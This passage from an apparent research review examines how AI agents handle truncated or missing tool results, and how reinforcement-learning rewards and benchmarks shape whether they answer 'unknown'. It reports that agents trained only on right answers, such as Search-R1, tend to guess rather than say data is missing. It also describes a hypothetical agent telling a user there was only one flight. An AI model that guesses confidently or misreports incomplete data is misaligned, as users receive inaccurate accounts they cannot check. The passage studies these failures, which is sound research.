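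The cuts also broke the JSON in every shortened result, which may have accidentally signaled to the agent that something was missing. In a controlled test, the agent named the faulty process in all 15 runs with cut results and in 14 of 15 with intact ones. But it made a median of 68 tool calls with cut results, compared with 53 with intact ones. When the researchers also reversed the order of the fields, the median was 76.

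The agent succeeded because this process was very active and also appeared in other results. In a larger recording, most of the evidence was in the part that the harness cut, and the agent found the fault in none of five runs, compared with three of six when the results were intact. Sehgal and colleagues don't establish whether the agent looked elsewhere because the broken JSON alerted it or only because it lacked the data.

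### False alarms, extra searches and ignored notices

A truncation flag shows that something is missing but not whether it matters. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a flag that goes up whenever software shortens a document to fit a model's input. The flag caught every case in which the cut removed the decisive passage, but these were only a third of the cases it flagged. That share depends on the test's design. The paper recommends rereading the document with a larger limit rather than rejecting every flagged request.

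False alarms from a search tool can be more expensive, because a refusal also withholds good passages. The strictest of Chandradevan and colleagues' detectors, a large language model, wrongly refused at least one search on 51.7% of the answerable HotpotQA questions when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent. The agent's accuracy on those questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%, while its share of "unknown" on unanswerable questions rose from 40.7% to 57.3%. If a correct "unknown" is worth as much as a correct answer, this trade pays off only when more than about a third of all questions are unanswerable:

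16.6 × u = 8.7 × (1 − u), so u = 34%

Here u is the share of unanswerable questions, and 16.6 and 8.7 are the gain and the loss in percentage points.

A message can also wrongly suggest that a command succeeded. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", so that the model doesn't mistake it for a failure. This is sensible when the command worked, but the coding agent that suppressed its own `grep` errors could have received the same sentence after all eight failed searches, unless the harness also checked the exit code.

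**Extra searches.** A notice itself takes only a few dozen tokens, but it can lead to more tool calls, each of which resends the conversation. In Kumar and Pandey's recordings, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between sessions and the average size of tool results for 4%. (Some of this is inevitable, since the cost of a session is the sum over its turns.)

Good wording can avoid much of the waste. When the refusal included an explanation, Qwen3-8B's average number of searches on the unanswerable HotpotQA questions rose from 1.4 to 4.1, all of them futile. When it also included advice to try another query or answer "unknown", the average was only 1.7. In Xu and Wu's experiment, naming the login tool used slightly fewer tokens than giving only the cause.

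Agents don't always fetch missing content even when they can. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a harness that removed old tool results from the conversation and gave the model a tool to retrieve them. The models rarely used the tool, and having it didn't make them more accurate than removal alone. The models may not have needed the removed results, so this is weaker evidence of a problem than an agent that ignores a count of two.

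Telling the agent that results are missing isn't always enough. Some WorkBench tasks required the agent to find the person with the fewest or most tasks, but the task search returned at most five results and no tool listed the people. Even an agent that knew about the limit couldn't have solved these WorkBench tasks. Styles and Miller raised the limit for that search to 200.

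## How training and benchmarks treat missing data

Search-R1 kept answering questions even when its search tool rejected every search, possibly because of how it was trained. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, "unknown" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

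### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "unknown", earns 0. An agent with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores better on average whenever the agent has any chance of being right.

A penalty c for wrong answers changes this. Answering now earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so abstaining is better when

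p < c / (1 + c)

Suppose an agent has 100 of the company's 1,240 invoices and can't get the rest. It estimates a 30% chance that the largest unpaid invoice is among the 100. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%. Naming the largest unpaid invoice it can see would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so answering "unknown" is better. With c = 0.25, the threshold is 20%, and guessing is better again.

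A developer can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give r points for "unknown". Abstaining is then better when p is below r, so the two schemes set the same threshold if r = c/(1 + c).

Both schemes depend on the agent's estimate of p. An agent that mistakes half a sales table for the whole table will be almost certain of its total, so a moderate penalty gives it no reason to abstain. Repeated penalties might still teach it to distrust certain results, such as those with exactly 100 rows. Without a penalty, scoring the final answer still encourages an agent to read the remaining pages if it can, because that makes a right answer more likely, but it doesn't encourage the agent to report that pages are missing.

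### Search-R1's reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used about the simplest reward possible: 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 if it doesn't. This taught the agent to search well, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 41% higher than the other tested ways of combining a model with search.

The prompt tells the model to search whenever it lacks knowledge and to answer when it needs no more information. The prompt doesn't cover what to do if the searches fail. If the model neither searches nor answers, the software adds a message telling the model that its action was incorrect and that it should rethink.

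One of the two training algorithms they used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. It calculates an "advantage" for each attempt and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose one of five attempts is right, three are wrong and one is "unknown". The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer has an advantage of +2 and each of the others has −0.5. Training therefore discourages "unknown" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If none of the five attempts is right, every advantage is zero, so training still doesn't favor "unknown" over a wrong answer.

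Like Search-R1, *ReSearch* (2025) trained a search agent with a reward that guesses could earn. It rewarded the correct format and gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one, so even a partly correct guess could earn credit.

Search-R1 almost never abstains, and Chandradevan and colleagues link this to its training, which did not reward answering "unknown". Even when the tool's refusal suggested that answer, Search-R1 gave it on only 4–5% of the unanswerable questions.

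The explanation is plausible, but Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove it. Models without this training, such as Qwen3-8B, abstained far more often, but they differ from Search-R1 in other ways too. Search-R1 is based on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It also kept its own prompt, while the other agents were prompted to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer. The experiment didn't include Qwen2.5-7B without the search training, and that model may have rarely abstained even before that training. A better test would compare two training runs that differ only in the reward.

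### Rewarding "unknown"

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (This is a different Zhang from the one in the Amazon study.) They first trained the model on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with different rewards for "unknown". These are the averages over three sets of multi-step questions:

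| Reward for "unknown" | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Set for each question (AWA-RL) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The reward affected how often this model abstained. But the model had never abstained after the example searches alone, so the reward of 0 failed to create a habit of abstaining rather than removing one.

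Without the example searches, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for "unknown" made the model give that answer 99.9% of the time. By the arithmetic above, it should have attempted an answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this result. In a group of four wrong answers and one "unknown" worth 0.05, the "unknown" has an advantage of +2, the same as the single right answer in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues also note that declining is easier than completing a multi-step search.

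Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question:

1. A version of the agent that doesn't abstain attempts each training question, which gives an estimate of p. The method treats anything below 5% as 5%.
2. The reward for "unknown" starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1.
3. If the agent abstains more often than expected during training, the reward falls. If it abstains less often, the reward rises.

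The best results came with γ = 0.2. Before the adjustment in step 3, "unknown" then earns 0.02 on a question the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering is better if p is above about 25%.

Compared with a reward of 0, AWA-RL produced 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much but reduced right ones by 64. AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward was less clear at more cautious settings. With γ = 0.5, it answered 48.4% of questions correctly and 21.0% incorrectly, both higher than with a fixed reward of 0.4.

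A benchmark that counted only right answers would still rank the agent trained with a reward of 0 above the AWA-RL agent. Deducting just 0.15 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

The test questions came from ordinary benchmarks with known answers, so the study doesn't measure whether the agent abstains when the source lacks the answer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method could make agents abstain more often on subjects where models have less knowledge, such as minority cultures.

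They also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data, with unpredictable results. When these made up 30% of the training questions, a model trained from scratch declined to answer 52% of the test questions, but one that had first learned from example searches declined only 2%.

**Learning from a model with hints.** *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) aims to teach an agent the reasoning that leads to a refusal as well as the refusal itself. During training, a copy of the model receives hints about how reliably it can answer from memory and how useful the search results are. The hints direct the copy to decline only if both sources are poor. The agent learns to imitate the copy's reasoning without seeing the hints. A separate penalty discourages the agent from declining when either source is good enough.

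The main measure is an "unreliability rate":

unreliability = 1 − (F1 + share of questions declined)

Averaged over nine benchmarks, the unreliability rate of a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 64.3% with an earlier method, KbPO, to 47.6%. For a model with 7 billion, it fell from 58.0% to 41.2%. But an agent that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Feng and colleagues report that F1, which here measures how correct the answers are, remained competitive on the two benchmarks related to the training data. The main results, however, combine right answers with refusals, so we can't tell from them how many right answers the agent lost.

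Both methods teach an agent to choose between a full answer and none. Neither specifically rewards an answer such as "at least 60 invoices are unpaid", which is often the most useful one an agent can give from a partial result.

### Simulated tools

Many benchmarks use simulated tools because real APIs change and fail. Li and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can't reproduce the silent failures they found, because a simulator follows an API's documentation and so lacks any behavior the documentation omits. If the invoice API had an undocumented limit of 100 records, a simulator based on the documentation would still return all 310 unpaid invoices, and the agent would never face a truncated result.

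Their examples include API-Bank, which reimplements 73 APIs in Python, and StableToolBench, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to imitate APIs. The argument is weaker for MirrorAPI, a simulator trained on requests and responses from more than 7,000 real API endpoints. It could learn an undocumented limit, but only if its training data included queries that reached it. Benchmark designers can also add a limit on purpose, as Zhao and colleagues did with their search tool.

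Live tools alone don't solve the problem. MCP-Bench connects agents to 28 live MCP servers, but Li and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind check only whether the agent reached the right answer, not whether the tool returned what the agent requested. If the reference answer came from the same limited tool, an incomplete answer would even count as correct.

### Benchmarks with incomplete responses

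*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks. One type is "incomplete responses", in which data is missing or partly truncated. A language model writes the faulty responses, and its instructions are tuned to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable.

In one example, a user asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The incomplete tool response lacks the cabin class and the number of bags that cost extra, but it still contains the total number of bags, so an agent that ignored the missing fields would answer correctly.

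A run succeeds only if the outcome is correct and every step is valid. Because every task remains solvable, an agent that stops and reports missing data fails, just like one that invents a value. These are the success rates of three models in four simulated services, without faults and with incomplete responses:

| Model | Airline | Delivery | In-store | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% → 44% | 49% → 43% | 59% → 13% | 74% → 43% |
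| o3 | 77% → 54% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 62% | 80% → 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% → 69% | 62% → 56% | 65% → 42% | 73% → 41% |

The paper calls the effect relatively mild in one place and severe in another, and the scores offer some support for both descriptions. The smaller differences aren't reliable. For delivery, the paper also reports a second set of fault-free scores for these models. These are 11 to 15 points lower than the first set, a larger difference than the drop that the incomplete responses apparently caused.

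Li and colleagues add that none of the benchmark's five types of tool fault covers a filter that the server silently ignores. Wang and colleagues based the types on logs of real interactions but, as Li and colleagues point out, do not report how often the faults occur in practice.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also cuts tool responses short, then uses code to check the final state of a simulated system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking. This check is more objective than having a language model judge the run, but it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user.

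One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database lists one for $500 and one for $300. If truncation removed the $300 flight, the agent would probably book the wrong one and fail. If it removed the $500 flight, the agent would pass even if it told the user there was only one flight.

When partial responses were the only fault, agents passed 78 of 80 runs (97.5%). This is weak evidence that they handle partial data well. At this setting, the benchmark alters roughly 15–20% of tool calls, so a run with only two calls would have a fault about a third of the time. Gupta doesn't count how many runs received a partial response. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

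The benchmark's faults also include empty responses, but the reported experiments apparently never used them. Empty responses appear in the settings for light faults, while the experiments ran either without faults or with the medium settings, which don't include them.
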